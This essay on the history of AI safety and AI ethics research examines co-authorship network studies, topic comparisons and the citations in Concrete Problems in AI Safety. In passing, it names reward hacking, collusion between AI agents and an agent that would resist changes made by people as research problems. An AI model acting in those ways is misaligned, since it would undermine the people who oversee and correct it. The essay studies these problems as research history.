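If safety and fairness researchers had formed one community, they would probably write papers together. Roytburg and Miller tested this in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched a list of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

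They called a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They classified authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 with at least two papers.

The headline result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the groups counts in each group's rate but only once in the total. For every 100 such ties, the two rates imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. The overall figure therefore seems to leave out every tie that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network.

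Some of those authors may count as mixed only because of their vocabulary. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so one phrase can match both. The study may therefore overcount people who work on both subjects, even though its main percentage makes the groups look further apart than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a handful of people hold the two groups together. Their abstract says that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. In a network where a few people write with many others, most paths run through those few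 whatever the groups are, so the divide between safety and ethics explains very little of this concentration.

Their best evidence of separation is the number of steps between researchers, where each step links two co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

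The study supports a moderate separation between the groups since 2020, but it can't show how they began. People who never write together may still read each other, and Roytburg and Miller accept that their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas. They chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence.

### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of ethics and safety research. For ethics, they used the 1,770 papers that appeared at FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, from 2018 onwards. For safety, they combined the 383 papers in their earlier survey, *AI Safety for Everyone*, with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. One of the two researchers sorted all 3,550 papers by hand, using titles and abstracts.

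Some topics belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers studied the environmental costs of AI, the use of algorithms to manage workers, data collection without consent, and whether people can contest automated decisions. Safety researchers studied tampering with rewards, self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents. Ethics researchers often worked with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did.

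The two groups also shared many concerns, including systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where data came from, and models that fail when conditions change. Their reasons often differed. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone responsible after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure.

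Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more similar, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They warn that this trend may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform.

This is evidence of persistence but not of transmission, since two groups that share fairly few co-authors are now working on some of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups which divide up the work and avoid hard questions may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. They don't count how often this happens, and neither study traces citations from one group to the other. The overlap could come from reading each other's work or from studying the same chatbots.

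### What later authors cited

Reference lists are a more direct record of influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good place to look because people on both sides of the argument treat it as the start of the technical field. Raji and Dobbe describe its 170 references as papers, but the list includes an open letter, a blog and a video of a Super Mario game.

| Tradition | References | Use in *Concrete Problems* |
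|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 0 | None |
| Machine ethics | 1, by Weld and Etzioni | One sentence on an earlier call for safety work |
| Fairness research | 6 | One in the introduction's list of concerns, and all six under a one-line question about discrimination |
| Verified aircraft and traffic systems | 3 | Praise, with the remark that such work has rarely covered machine learning |
| Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their two institutes | At least 11 | Credit for studying some of the same problems more philosophically |

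The insiders' account does best in this comparison, and the details of *Concrete Problems* support it further. The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", one of the nine problems on Muehlhauser's list from *Creating Friendly AI*, and credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with studying it. On negative side effects, it credits a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute about machines designed to have little impact. That credit is much better evidence of influence than the likeness between side effects and Bostrom's paperclip machine, though it shows a debt to a colleague of Bostrom's and not to the paperclip story.

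The reference to Weld and Etzioni is harder to interpret. At least one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* knew their paper, which was the closest earlier treatment of side effects. Yet *Concrete Problems* describes it in one sentence near the end, long after discussing side effects, and notes only that it proposed ways to formalise Asimov's law and dealt mainly with classical planning.

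The two papers also share a difficulty. *Concrete Problems* first considers penalising an agent for any difference between the world's present state and its starting state. Such an agent would resist changes made by people as well as its own. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this problem by assuming that only the agent changes anything. *Concrete Problems* then suggests comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, but notes that this is not simple either, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

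The later paper goes further than the 1994 paper, but its reasoning would be complete without the reference to it. The reference shows transmission in the weak sense that someone knew the earlier work. Transmission in the stronger sense would require the 1994 paper to have helped the later researchers see the problem.

*Concrete Problems* treats fairness research similarly. It calls the subject urgent and promising and expects fruitful overlap, but its five problems don't draw on the six fairness works it cites. This is evidence that the two fields were on good terms, and it counts against a common origin.

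Wiener gets more credit in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, published three years later. In a passage that a reader copied into *Book Notes*, Russell says that Wiener's 1960 article pointed out the drawback of building machines that maximise a fixed objective. By calling the article "prescient but little-known", Russell comes close to admitting that most of the field had not learned the point from Wiener.

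The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites three works on machine ethics that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote or edited between 2005 and 2011. Surveys cite widely, so these references show that researchers had heard of machine ethics by 2023, but they don't show that any alignment method came from it.

LessWrong's own early reading is less favourable to machine ethics. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* omits Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. In date order, its entries go straight from a 1994 essay by Robin Hanson on uploaded minds to a 1997 piece by Bostrom.

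### What reference lists leave out

Citation databases cover much early work on AI safety badly because of where it appeared. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, though even *Concrete Problems* circulated as one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because these usually lack the necessary data about authors and dates. Both choices made the studies manageable, but together they remove a large part of the insiders' writing.

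*Concrete Problems* acknowledges such debts with unusual care. It credits informal online posts by two of its authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of the paper. An author less interested in forums, or more concerned with appearances, could have used the same ideas and cited only journals. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence about influence than a present one. Yudkowsky's early work poses a similar problem, because he cited so little that it is hard to tell from his references what he had read.

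Conversation leaves even fewer traces. In a footnote, *Concrete Problems* thanks the researcher Greg Wayne for suggesting a way to make an agent's goals easy for an observer to infer. The acknowledgements name 29 people, including Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, and Marcello Herreshoff, who had written with him about self-modifying AI, but they don't record what each person contributed. A remark in conversation may have influenced the paper more than any of its 170 references, or the people named may only have corrected typing errors.

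References can also suggest influence where there was none. Authors like to cite famous predecessors, because a problem looks more serious if it worried Wiener or Turing than if it came from a mailing list. They also add papers that reviewers request, or that they first read when searching for related work after finishing the argument. One way to check for influence is to ask what else a paper would lose if the reference were removed. *Concrete Problems* would lose the source it names for an earlier version of its problem if Armstrong's post were removed, but only a sentence if Weld and Etzioni were.

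### Where the missing evidence might be

Several of the open questions are small enough for one historian to answer.

- **Did the mailing lists know the older work?** A search of the Extropians' and SL4 archives up to June 2001 for Wiener, Weld, Etzioni and Allen would help. A discussion of any of them that Yudkowsky joined would revive the case for transmission. Silence would weaken it, although members also talked in chat channels and at parties.
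- **When did Weld and Etzioni enter *Concrete Problems*?** Dated drafts and comments would show whether the paper was there from the start or came in when someone filled out the section on related work.
- **What did Bostrom draw on?** The bibliography of *Superintelligence* fills twenty pages, and anyone with a copy can search it for Wiener, machine ethics and fairness research. Drafts and letters from his Oxford institute could then show which entries had shaped the argument. Since the institute closed in 2024, somebody should find out who holds them.
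- **When did Russell find Wiener's article?** The successive editions of his textbook with Peter Norvig, and his lecture notes, might show whether he knew it before he began to work on alignment. The endnotes of *Human Compatible* would show whether he gave machine ethics and fairness research similar credit.
- **Did Minsky get "The Monkey's Paw" from Wiener?** Letters or lecture notes from MIT could settle this. They might also preserve something of the laboratory conversations that Muehlhauser said nobody had recorded.

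Interviews could fill some gaps, especially about those conversations, but people tend to remember a tidier path than the one they took. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) in August 2016, Dario Amodei traced his interest in AI safety to reinforcement learning, which was beginning to control physical things such as robots and cars. Yet he had been on the 2011 call about the Singularity Institute's work. These facts are compatible, since a person may hear an argument and only take it up years later for their own reasons. An interviewer with the record of that call could ask him what he thought of the argument in 2011 and check his answer against what he wrote at the time.
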